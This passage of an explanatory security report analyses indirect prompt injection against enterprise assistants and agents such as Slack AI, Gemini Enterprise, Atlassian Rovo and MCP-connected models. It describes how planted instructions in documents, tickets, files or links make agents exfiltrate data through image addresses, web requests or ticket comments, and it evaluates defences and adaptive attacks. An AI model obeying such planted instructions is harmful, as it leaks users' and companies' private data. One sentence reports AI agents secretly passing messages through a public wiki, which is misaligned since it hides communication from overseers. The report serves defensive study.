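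A developer can prevent this leak by turning off two preview settings whenever the bot posts a message. Anthropic's connector didn't turn them off. Anthropic had stopped maintaining the connector by the time Embrace The Red published the advisory, but people were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can talk to in messaging apps, was also exposed to this leak by default when used through Telegram.

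Images create a similar problem, because a browser normally loads them as soon as a reply appears. One defence is to load images only from a list of approved websites. EchoLeak got past such a list by using a Microsoft Teams address. Willison described another failure in January 2026. The email assistant Superhuman AI allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. An attacker's email made the assistant put the contents of dozens of sensitive emails into an image address that pointed to a Google Form, and Google stored them where the attacker could read them.

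Stricter rules can fail too. Anthropic designed a tool for its Claude chatbot that could open only exact addresses the user had typed or Claude's search tool had returned. The design impressed Willison (2026), but he reports in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that a researcher named Ayush Paul found a flaw in it.

Data can leak even through a company's own tools. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* describes a flaw in which Google's Gemini assistant wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event. In many companies' calendar setups, the attacker could read that event.

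### When planted text starts a new search

In the Slack case, the key and the attacker's message had to appear in the same search results. This isn't necessary if the assistant can search again, as a flaw called GeminiJack showed in 2025. Noma Security found the flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's set of AI tools for companies, which can search employees' emails, calendars and documents.

SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes an example from Noma in which an attacker shares a document about budgets that contains hidden instructions, without notifying anyone. When an employee asks Gemini to show the company's budgets, Gemini retrieves the document and follows the instructions to search for other material, such as files containing "salary" or "API key". Gemini then puts the results into the address of an image on the attacker's server,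 which the employee's browser tries to load. The employee also gets the budget information, so nothing seems wrong.

The attacker therefore only needs to predict a question that will retrieve the planted document. The secret can be unrelated to that question, as long as the assistant can access it. If the wiki bot worked this way, an executive who asked about staging access could unknowingly expose salary data to the attacker.

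Permission checks wouldn't have helped here either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Gemini searched data it was authorised to use. Companies choose in advance which sources it can search, and that choice applies to every user's queries. If a company had not included email, this flaw could not have exposed its email.

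Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate and that it had mitigated the flaw. The press accounts differ on whether Noma reported the flaw in May or June 2025, and none gives a success rate. Google also separated Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness, from Gemini Enterprise. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, Noma said that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details of its fix, so other companies can't easily copy it.

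An attacker may be able to steal data without planting a document. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security company Varonis used a crafted link to give instructions to Microsoft 365 Copilot's company search. One click on the link was enough to expose emails and private files. Restricting who can edit the wiki would not prevent this kind of theft.

### Are language models confusable by nature?

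Hardy's compiler was a confused deputy that engineers could fix. But in December 2025, David C, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a model has no such boundary. David C concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

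Companies trust human assistants with confidential files even though an assistant might also fall for a fake instruction. But they don't rely only on the assistant's judgment. They might require a second signature on large payments, for example, so that one fooled employee can't do too much damage. David C similarly advises developers to use ordinary software rules to limit what the system can do, rather than depend on the model to recognise every trick.

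Hardy's story also suggests that it may be possible to secure a bot even if its model can be confused. Hardy's solution changed what customers could hand to the compiler, so that a malicious request would fail even if the compiler tried to carry it out. The compiler didn't have to recognise suspicious file names.

David C recommends a rule with a similar effect, which he credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers shouldn't have access to powerful tools. The same rule could limit which pages a wiki bot combines. If e₁ to eₙ are the people who can edit any of the pages in the prompt, then for a user v

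allowed pages = R(v) ∩ R(e₁) ∩ … ∩ R(eₙ)

The bot may use only pages that the user and all of those editors can read. Once the open page on staging access is in the prompt, the software must leave out the restricted page with the password, because most of the open page's 3,000 editors can't read it. Even if the model then obeyed all of the attacker's instructions, it could reveal only wiki pages the attacker could already read. The rule would have to apply to later searches too, or an attack like GeminiJack could still fetch the password.

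The formula counts only people with edit rights, so it would miss a supplier whose text an employee had pasted into the page. It also makes the bot less useful, because a database engineer whose question needs both the open procedure and the restricted password couldn't get them in one answer. The software could instead prepare two answers in separate prompts, one from the open pages and one from the restricted ones, and show them to her side by side.

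## What changes when the bot acts on what it reads

In the Slack AI case, the model only wrote a reply, and an employee had to click a link for the theft to work. With the right tools, a bot can leak data without a click. Suppose the company gives its staging bot tools to search the wiki, open web addresses, create and edit tickets, add accounts to access groups, and edit wiki pages. Instead of asking how to get access to the staging database, the employee now tells the bot to get it for her.

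### The read-then-act loop

Such a bot usually has a read-then-act design, in which the model that reads retrieved text also chooses the next action. The software around the model runs a loop:

```
context = operator's instructions + employee's request

repeat, up to a set number of rounds:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a reply:
        post the reply and stop
    result = run the tool call in output
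    context = context + output + result
```

The context is everything the model has received so far. In the staging example, the model first outputs a tool call to search the wiki. The software runs the search, adds five passages to the context and calls the model again. The model reads the procedure and outputs another tool call to open a ticket. The software adds the ticket number to the context, and the loop continues until the model writes a reply.

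The last line of the loop creates the risk, because the next tool call depends on the result, which may be a passage from the attacker's page. The passage also stays in the context, so it can affect tool calls several rounds later. If a planted instruction makes the bot open an address on the attacker's server, the server can return a page with more instructions. The attacker can then respond to what the bot finds and doesn't have to plan the whole attack in advance.

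A bot that only answers questions doesn't run the model in a loop. Its software searches the wiki once, calls the model once and posts the reply. A planted page can make the reply false or put a dangerous link in it, but the model can't choose a tool.

In a third design, a programmer fixes the actions before the model reads any wiki text. The staging procedure, for example, might be code that opens a ticket, waits for the manager's approval and then adds the employee to the group. A wiki passage might still supply a detail, such as the group's name, but it can't add a step. The design therefore protects better against planted commands than against planted facts, since a false group name could still give the employee the wrong access.

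A builder can find out which design a bot has by sending it the same request several times and changing the wiki text each time. If the text can change which tools the bot calls, or in what order, the bot is read-then-act.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent partly by its ability to plan a sequence of actions and change its surroundings through tools. An agent could make its whole plan before reading anything, but builders like the read-then-act loop because real tasks contain surprises. If the ticket system returns an error because the form now requires a project code, a fixed program stops, while a bot using the loop can look up the code and try again.

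### How bad the consequences can get

The same planted page can do very different amounts of harm, depending on the bot's tools.

| Consequence | In the staging example | What a person must still do | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | The bot describes a false procedure | Follow the procedure | Correct the page and tell the employee |
| A bad link | The reply links to a fake login page | Click and enter a password | Change the password |
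| An outgoing request | The bot opens an address that contains the staging password | Nothing | Change the password, though nobody can recall other kinds of data |
| A changed permission | The bot adds the attacker's account to the access group | Nothing | Remove the account, though the attacker may already have copied the data |
| An edited wiki page | The bot copies the attacker's text into a second page | Nothing for the edit, but somebody must use the page before it does further harm | Find and restore every page the bot changed |

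The biggest change comes between the second row and the third, where the employee loses her chance to stop the attack. Suppose the attacker's page enters the prompt in 100 conversations and the model obeys it 2% of the time. If the theft also requires a click, and one employee in five clicks, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.2)^100 ≈ 33%

If the bot opens the address itself, the chance is

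1 − (1 − 0.02)^100 ≈ 87%

Both rates are invented, and the formula treats the conversations as independent, so the true chances could be lower. But an attacker who wants one password needs the bot to obey only once, so even a low rate of obedience per conversation can be enough over a few months.

How often a bot obeys instructions stored in the wiki also depends on the action they call for, as Chang and colleagues found with GPT-4o. A bot that refuses to change permissions may still open a web address.

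Further down the table, the harm generally depends less on a person's mistake. The edited page comes last because it is the only consequence that adds more of the attacker's text to the knowledge base. The rows are not strictly in order of damage, since a wrong answer that leads an engineer to delete a live database is worse than a changed permission on an empty test database.

### Rovo and the uploaded file

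Atlassian has its own assistant, Rovo, which works across Confluence, the ticket tracker Jira and connected apps such as Slack. In August 2026, the security company PromptArmor published an attack on it that reached the third row of the table. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes these steps:

1. An employee uploads a file that appears to be a guide to organising a backlog of tickets. It contains a hidden instruction.
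2. The employee asks Rovo to organise their Jira tickets, and Rovo searches Jira and Confluence.
3. Following the hidden instruction, Rovo adds the contents of the tickets and documents to the address of a page on the attacker's website, then opens that address.
4. The attacker reads the contents in the website's log.

Rovo sent the request to the outside site without asking anyone for approval. An employee who reopened the chat later would see suggested ticket updates and no trace of the theft. Only the final tool call served the attacker, and the search before it wasn't suspicious because organising tickets requires reading them.

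PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click". The Hacker News (2026) disputes this description because the victim still has to upload the file and make a request. But both are ordinary things to do with an assistant, and the employee could not tell from either that data was about to leave the company.

PromptArmor demonstrated the attack only with an uploaded file. It claims that the instruction could also come from other sources, such as support tickets, web pages or connected apps. This is plausible, since text from all of these can enter the model's context. But an employee who uploads a guide and asks for help with its subject has in effect recommended that guide to the model. The model might be less likely to follow an instruction in a passage it found by searching. PromptArmor gives no success rate for any source, so we can't tell from its report how much this difference would affect an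 attack through a planted wiki page.

#### The switch that left a tool behind

Atlassian lets administrators turn off web search for a whole organisation. PromptArmor did so, and the attack still worked. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but didn't remove the tool for opening search results, and that tool would open any address, including one that Rovo had built from private data.

An administrator could easily misunderstand this setting. Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* describes two switches. One controls whether Rovo can search the web, and the other, called "Web access", controls whether it can open public web pages. Turning off only the first leaves page access on. PromptArmor doesn't report testing the attack with both switches off. Atlassian's description suggests that this should block the tool used in the attack, but Atlassian warns that a connected tool may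 not be blocked, because connected apps have separate settings.

Atlassian's instructions are undated and don't mention PromptArmor's report, so they don't show whether both switches existed when PromptArmor ran its test, or whether Atlassian has since fixed the flaw.

#### Atlassian's response

PromptArmor reported the flaw on May 23, 2026, and received a case number two days later. It followed up in June and July, then published its report on August 5, stating that Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News found no confirmation of a fix by August 8, and neither report shows that attackers had used the technique against a real company.

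SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, an article about a different Rovo flaw, includes a statement from Atlassian. The company said it was helping customers set up protective controls and investing in "additional solutions". It pointed out that the untrusted content reaches Rovo only if someone with access to the customer's Atlassian site provides it, and it advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. The statement didn't mention a fix for the file attack.

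This advice would help with a file from an unknown website, but much less with a wiki, where the employee doesn't choose which passages the bot retrieves and a planted page may appear under a trusted colleague's name. Checking a file by eye also won't reveal an instruction the attacker has hidden.

The attack also contradicts a reassurance that some customers may have read on Atlassian's community site. In *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, Colon (2026), a volunteer "community champion" and not an Atlassian employee, answered "No." Colon argued that Rovo treats malicious text in files as data, not commands, and that it checks permissions before anything reaches the model. PromptArmor's test is a counterexample to the first claim. The second may be true, but the permission check didn't help because the employee had permission to read everything Rovo sent out.

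### RovoBlast and the instruction in a link

Researchers at the security company Varonis found another way, which they called RovoBlast, to make Rovo send out private data. The results looked much the same as in the file attack, but the instruction was in a link rather than a file, ticket or wiki page.

Rovo accepted links that filled in its chat box with text. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) explains that when a logged-in employee clicked such a link, Rovo ran the text as if the employee had typed it, without warning or asking for confirmation. The researchers showed they could then steal Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint files containing personal data. They sent the data out using ResearchAgent, a built-in Rovo tool that can browse websites in several steps without help.

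| | The file attack | RovoBlast |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instruction was | In a file that Rovo read | In a link |
| How it reached the model | As material for the task | As the employee's own request |
| What the employee did | Uploaded the file and made a request | Clicked once |
| How the data left | A tool for opening web addresses | A browsing agent |
| Status | No confirmed fix by August 8, 2026 | Fixed on July 8, 2026 |

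RovoBlast is therefore not a case of indirect prompt injection as this report uses the term. A model that perfectly separated its user's requests from retrieved text would still have followed the attacker's instructions, because the software presented them as the user's. Restricting who can edit the wiki wouldn't have helped either.

The flaw was also easier to fix, since Atlassian could change how Rovo handled links without making the model better at judging text. According to loacker's *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, the record on the bug-reporting site Bugcrowd, such links no longer insert and run an attacker's instructions. The reporter confirmed that the fix worked. Atlassian received the report in November 2025, paid a $6,000 bounty in January 2026 and deployed the fix that July.

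PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks after that fix. Both attacks depended on Rovo's ability to send private data to an address the attacker chose. If PromptArmor was right, Atlassian had blocked one route for injecting instructions but had not removed that ability.

### A support ticket that steers an engineer's agent

An attacker can sometimes collect the data without a website. In June 2025, researchers at Cato Networks, another security company, showed that an agent could deliver the data through the targeted company's own ticket system.

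Many companies let customers open support tickets through Atlassian's Jira Service Management. Engineers at these companies can connect an AI model to their Atlassian data using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) had an outsider submit a ticket containing a planted instruction. When a support engineer used the connected model to process the ticket, the model fetched internal data with the engineer's permissions and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

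The outsider never had access to the MCP connection. The engineer unwittingly supplied the permissions to another confused deputy, and the write tool exposed the data, as the web tool had in the Rovo attacks. Turning off web access would not have helped, because the data went to a page in the company's own system that a customer was allowed to open, rather than to an outside address.

Cato's demonstration also indirectly supports PromptArmor's claim about support tickets, but it used a different assistant a year earlier, and the researchers give no success rate. They blame the general design, in which a model with internal permissions processes text from outsiders, rather than a flaw specific to Atlassian. Cato benefits from this conclusion because it sells a product that can block or flag edits by such agents, but the demonstration fits the conclusion.

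An attacker can use the staging bot to leak data through any place the bot can write to and the attacker can read, such as a ticket, a Slack channel or the comments under a wiki page. A builder who lists only the bot's internet connections will miss all three.

Waizel and colleagues also describe a longer attack, which they didn't demonstrate. An attacker who has taken over a business partner's email account submits a feature request with an instruction planted in it. When a product manager uses an AI tool to reply, the instruction makes the tool add a comment to every open Jira issue, with a link to a fake Confluence page. The next day, a tester clicks the link and the page installs malware. Neither the product manager nor the tester has to read the original request closely, and the tester has no reason to connect the comment with it.

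### When the bot writes to the wiki

Those comments would add text to the company's records that a bot searching Jira could retrieve. This is the danger of write-back, in which a bot saves its output to the knowledge base it searches.

Write-back has legitimate uses, such as adding common questions to an FAQ page or turning a long Slack discussion into a guide. But if the attacker's passage was in the prompt when the bot wrote the guide, the guide may contain the attacker's false procedure or a copy of the planted instruction. Deleting the original page does not remove this copied material. An employee who pastes a bot's answer into a report can cause the same problem, but a bot can do it far more often and without anyone noticing.

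The copy may also look more trustworthy than the original, because the page history will name the bot as the author and employees may take the text for an official summary. Treating the bot as the author can also defeat the permission rule in the previous section, which allows a bot to combine only pages that all the editors of the text in its prompt can read. If the software counts the bot as the new page's only editor, and the bot's account can read everything, the rule no longer restricts anything. To prevent this, the software would have to record whose text was in the prompt when the bot wrote the page and count those people as editors of the page too.

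A planted instruction could even ask the bot to include the instruction itself in whatever it saves. Suppose each copy enters the prompt r times before somebody deletes it, and each time there is a chance c that the bot saves another copy. The average number of new copies from each one is

R = r × c

With r at 40 and c at 5%, each copy produces two more on average, so the number of copies tends to grow. With c at 1%, each copy produces 0.4 on average, and the copies tend to die out after an average total of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, including the original.

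These figures are invented, and the growth can't continue for long on one subject, because the copies would compete for the same five places in the search results and r would fall. But the copies could also push the correct procedure out of the results for the employee asking about staging, even though the attacker planted only one page.

The closest experimental evidence concerns agent memory, a store of notes that an agent keeps from one conversation to the next. Chu reports that an attack called MINJA got malicious records into agents' memory with a 98.2% success rate, using only queries to the agent. That figure doesn't measure whether the agent later obeys the saved text, which is a separate step with its own success rate. A wiki also differs from agent memory because it has human editors, who may notice a strange page.

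Better evidence on the later steps is scarce. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026, and none of their benchmarks tested attacks that build up over several sessions. A company that lets its bot edit the wiki therefore can't look up how likely a planted instruction is to survive there.

Agents can also use a wiki to pass messages to each other without an outside attacker. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did this on a public programming wiki.

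### Does human approval solve the problem?

One remedy is to let the bot propose actions but require a person to approve them. The employee would see that the bot was about to send a password to an unknown website, and she would refuse. Atlassian similarly advises customers who connect AI agents to its products to require clear approval requests before any action that changes data or state. In response to the Cato demonstration, Willison (2025) recommended human confirmation before an agent posts a reply that an attacker might be able to see.

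The two recommendations cover different actions. In the Rovo file attack, the harmful step was opening a web page, which changes nothing in Jira or Confluence. A company that followed Atlassian's wording literally wouldn't have required approval for that step, and the attack would have succeeded. Willison's version is better because it covers any action whose result an attacker could see, so opening an outside address needs approval as much as posting a public comment does.

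#### What the person sees

In the Cato demonstration, the support engineer chose to use the model on the ticket but didn't know that the ticket contained instructions. A confirmation box asking whether to add a comment to the ticket might not have helped, since support engineers routinely add comments to tickets. The engineer would have needed to see the full text of the comment and a reminder that the customer could read it.

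If the model writes the summary that the employee reads before approving an action, the attacker's text may influence that summary. A planted instruction could make the bot describe an outgoing request as "checking the staging guide". Ordinary software should therefore write the approval request from the tool call, showing the exact address, account or text involved.

Even an accurate request may be hard to judge. An attacker can encode stolen data to look like the random characters found in many web addresses, or collect it through a well-known site, as the attacker did with Google Forms in the Superhuman case. An employee who asked for staging access also may not know which group she should join.

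#### How often they see it

If a bot asks for approval too often, people get into the habit of saying yes. Again using invented numbers, if an employee reviews 30 actions a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, she would see a malicious one about every 333 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Many people probably wouldn't read the ten-thousandth request as carefully as the first, though Atlassian's note gives no figures on how often reviewers catch a bad request.

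Asking users for approval less often creates a different problem. Varonis points out that when one agent carries out a chain of steps, the software has fewer chances to warn or interrupt the user. An employee who approves a task called "research staging access" at the start has in effect approved every page the agent opens.

#### Harm spread over several steps

Approving each step separately may not be enough either. Chu notes that attacks on agents can do harm by combining authorised actions that are each harmless alone. The staging bot might first ask one employee to approve adding a contractor to a group called "staging readers", which looks reasonable. A week later, in another conversation, it might ask a different employee to let that group open a reporting database. This also looks reasonable if the second employee doesn't know who has joined the group. Together, the two approvals give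 the contractor access that neither employee meant to grant.

#### Where approval works

Approval works best when the action is rare, its effect is clear from the request, and the reviewer has the knowledge and authority to decide. Permission changes often meet these conditions. If a manager receives a request to give a named employee on her team access to the staging database, she can judge it without reading the wiki page that prompted it. She will probably also notice if the account belongs to a stranger.

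Web requests meet the conditions poorly, because a bot may make dozens of them for one task. Wiki edits fall in between. A page's owner can review a two-sentence change but may miss a planted line in a new 3,000-word guide, especially if the rest is correct.

The company in the staging example already requires a manager's approval before anyone joins the access group. Its bot should keep that step and send the approval request to the manager, not to the employee who asked. This would stop the attacker's page from adding an account unnoticed, but the manager would not see any web address the bot opened while looking up the procedure.

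## Training, marking and filtering retrieved text

A manager can refuse an odd access request, but only after the bot has read the attacker's page and acted on it. The builder could instead try to make the model ignore planted instructions.

There is a strong case for putting most of the effort into training, marking and filtering. Restricting what a bot can search or do makes it less useful, but a model that resists instructions in retrieved text could keep access to the whole wiki and all its tools. The same resistance would cover support tickets, uploaded files and any other source the builder overlooked. A model's developer can also improve it once for every customer, which is easier than getting thousands of companies to choose the right settings.

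Resistance to prompt injection has also improved quickly. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 on a newer Gray Swan test. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is probably large.

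### Marking the passages

The method that takes the least work is to change how retrieved text looks to the model. Microsoft researchers proposed a version called spotlighting in 2024. In its simplest form, the software generates a random string for each request, puts it before and after every passage, and tells the model in the system prompt to treat anything between the strings as material to read and never as an instruction. The string has to be unpredictable because an attacker who knew it could type it into the staging page and make the rest of the page look as if it came from outside the passage.

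The software can also put a special character between the words of a passage to signal throughout that the text came from outside. More drastically, it can encode the passage, for example in Base64, which rewrites any text using 64 characters. A planted instruction then looks like a string of letters and digits rather than an order. The model has to decode the passage to use it, and a weaker model may garble legitimate procedures when it does.

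Spotlighting needs no retraining, so a builder can add it in an afternoon, but it works only if the model doesn't follow instructions in the marked text. Microsoft uses it with hardened system prompts and a detection tool called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

### Training the model to rank its sources

Training can make a model more likely to respect them. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, teaches a model the ranking of operator, user and tool output described earlier. Developers write training examples in which these levels conflict. For instance, an employee might ask for the staging procedure while a retrieved passage contains an order to reply only with a link. The target reply gives the procedure, and developers hope that after many such examples the model will ignore orders from lower levels in situations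 it hasn't seen. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* summarises the original finding as an improvement in resistance but gives no figure.

SecAlign, a method from 2025, uses pairs of replies. For each prompt containing a planted instruction, the researchers supply a good reply g, which does the user's task, and a bad reply b, which obeys the attacker. They then train the model to prefer g. A common way to do this is direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model to reduce

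loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(g)/π₀(g)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] )

Here π(g) and π(b) are the probabilities that the model being trained gives the good reply and the bad reply, and π₀(g) and π₀(b) are the same probabilities before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to each pair. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.626. The model therefore learns from the contrast between the replies, not just from copying good ones.

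### Binding execution to a named instruction

A newer method, LLMON, makes the software state which instruction the model should carry out. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, trained two of IBM's Granite models to use it. For the staging question, a bot built this way would work roughly as follows:

1. The software puts the operator's rules, the employee's question and each of the five passages in separate blocks, each with a type and an identifier.
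2. It adds an execution block that names the question as the instruction to carry out and the passages as its input.
3. The model carries out the named instruction and treats everything in the input as material to read, however it is phrased.

Reserved tokens mark the edges of the blocks. Text typed on a wiki page can't produce these tokens, so an attacker can't use it to close a block early, as they could with a predictable delimiter.

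LLMON also suits bots that follow runbooks. Its execution block determines which text counts as an instruction, so the software could name an approved runbook there and leave all other wiki text as input. Shbita and colleagues did not test such a bot, and somebody would still have to decide which runbooks to approve.

The training data contained 4.4 million examples. In some, the researchers added up to three competing instructions that the execution block didn't name, without changing the correct reply. Another 130,000 examples had attacks planted in the input. The table compares the resulting models with versions of the same models that had ordinary chat training. "3B" and "8B" mean three and eight billion parameters.

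| Share of attacks that succeeded | 3B, ordinary | 3B, LLMON | 8B, ordinary | 8B, LLMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published attacks hidden in task text | 100% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| Published attacks hidden in tool results | 99.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| IBM's own indirect attacks | 97.2% | 15.4% | 99.3% | 20.2% |

The last row comes from IBM's security team, which used software to vary a set of starting prompts with several attack strategies. LLMON still helped a great deal, but far more attacks got through than on the published tests. Unfamiliar attacks also succeeded more often than those resembling the training data (21.0% versus 9.7% against the 3B model).

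The protection has modest drawbacks. The extra markers lengthen the prompt by about 7 to 15%, and the 8B model's average mathematics test score fell from 84.1 to 79.6. Shbita and colleagues describe the result as learned behaviour rather than a guarantee, and they tested only small models from one family.

### Screening passages with a classifier

A builder can also try to keep planted instructions away from the model. Before a passage enters the prompt, a separate classifier estimates the probability that it contains an attack, and the software removes or flags any passage that scores above a chosen threshold. Most of these classifiers are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks.

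Because nearly all wiki passages are legitimate, even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a wiki has 100,000 passages, ten of them planted, and a classifier flags 90% of the planted ones and 1% of the others. It flags nine planted passages and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged passages is an attack. The legitimate ones would probably include the security team's training page and many runbooks, which are full of commands.

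A classifier can also only find what an attack looks like in the text, which is why EchoLeak's innocent-looking email got past Microsoft's filter.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually test defences against known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued that this gives misleading results. They tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks that adapted to each defence.

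Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes attack texts, tries them against the defended model, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best to write the next batch. In some tests, a language model wrote the new texts and improved through reinforcement learning as it went. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

The table shows the automated results for defences against planted instructions in which an agent or a classifier had to resist the attack.

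| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the retrieved text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on pairs of good and bad replies | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | 71% |
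| MELON | Runs the task again with a harmless request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had given very different results, with success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Many of the successful new attacks presented the harmful action as a routine step that company policy required before the user's task could go ahead, just as an honest runbook might describe a real requirement.

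The reason for the gap applies to any security test of this kind. A fixed set of n attacks, a₁ to aₙ, measures an average, while an attacker looks for a maximum:

fixed test: (1/n) [ s(a₁) + … + s(aₙ) ]

attacker: the largest s(a) they can find among all possible texts

Here s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds. If 99 of 100 attacks never work and one always does, the measured success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time. The test set also can't include attacks that nobody has written yet, and if the developers trained the defence on similar attacks, the test is likely to overstate how well it resists unfamiliar ones.

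A wiki attacker may not have the advantages Nasr and colleagues had, so their success rate of over 90% is not a forecast of how often a real attack on a wiki would succeed. They assumed plenty of computing power and let the program try each defence many times. When they attacked classifiers, the program also received the classifier's confidence score for each attempt. An employee who edits the staging page sees only the bot's replies, and hundreds of strange questions might attract attention.

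But attackers can get around some of these limits. Several of the classifiers are publicly available, so an attacker could practise on a copy. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in the competition between them broke every one, even with only limited feedback. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some careless attackers.

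#### A layered chatbot defence

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* combines several of these methods. Its software screens the user's message, tags each part of the prompt by source, scans retrieved passages for known attack patterns, and checks the reply before sending it. Together, these steps cut the average success rate of attacks across three older models from 71.4% to 11.3%. The software wrongly blocked or altered 4.8% of harmless questions.

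This result doesn't meet Nasr and colleagues' standard because the test used a fixed set of 284 attacks. Only 100 of those came through retrieved documents. The paper acknowledges that someone who knew the patterns and thresholds could write attacks to avoid them. Many of the attacks were made by rewording others before the data was split, so versions of the same attack may be in both the training and test sets. The dataset's size is unclear because the sources listed in the text add up to 2,240 attacks, while the table lists 2,840.

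Eight of the 32 attacks that got through were instructions in retrieved documents that the scanner missed because they were phrased as suggestions. This weakness appeared without anyone adapting the attacks to the scanner.

The framework's ranking of sources is also a poor fit for an open wiki. It puts retrieved text above the user and below the operator, whereas OpenAI ranks users above tool output. At the company in the staging example, a page that 3,000 people can edit would outrank the employee asking the question. The framework's ranking might make sense for the product manuals and FAQs in the test's 500-document knowledge base, which a company could check before adding them.

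### How current models do

Nasr and colleagues noted that in image recognition, training on attacks had worked only when the attacks kept improving during training. OpenAI now does something similar with text. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker, trained through self-play, that looks for weaknesses so that OpenAI can train its models to resist them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% per attempt for an earlier model to 0.21% for Astra. These tests used GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used in training, so they may overstate Astra's resistance. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a higher attack success rate of 2.87% for a related model, so a builder can't assume that the whole family matches Astra, the flagship.

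Outside tests are more informative. Gray Swan runs a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and turns some of the attacks into benchmarks. OpenAI's card uses 1,810 attacks from the early 2026 arenas. Anthropic's test of Opus 5 used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. Gray Swan also publishes a newer tracker, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

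| Model | Test | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's card, 1,130 attacks | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's card, 1,130 attacks | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's card, 1,810 attacks | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's card, 1,810 attacks | 27.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan's tracker | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 94.3% |

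GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice in the table with different results, so the two companies' tests are not equally hard, and the table does not show that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. The differences within the tracker, however, are too large to dismiss. The two worst models in the table have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A company that hosts such a model to keep its wiki private may be choosing one that is much easier to attack.

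Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than Opus 5, reports similar or better performance on every prompt-injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

#### What the tests leave out

The Gray Swan benchmarks use attacks that people wrote in competitions, which makes them a better test than a list of old attacks. But they are fixed collections, and Anthropic's consists of attacks that work on many models. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 for a month might succeed more than 2.0% of the time.

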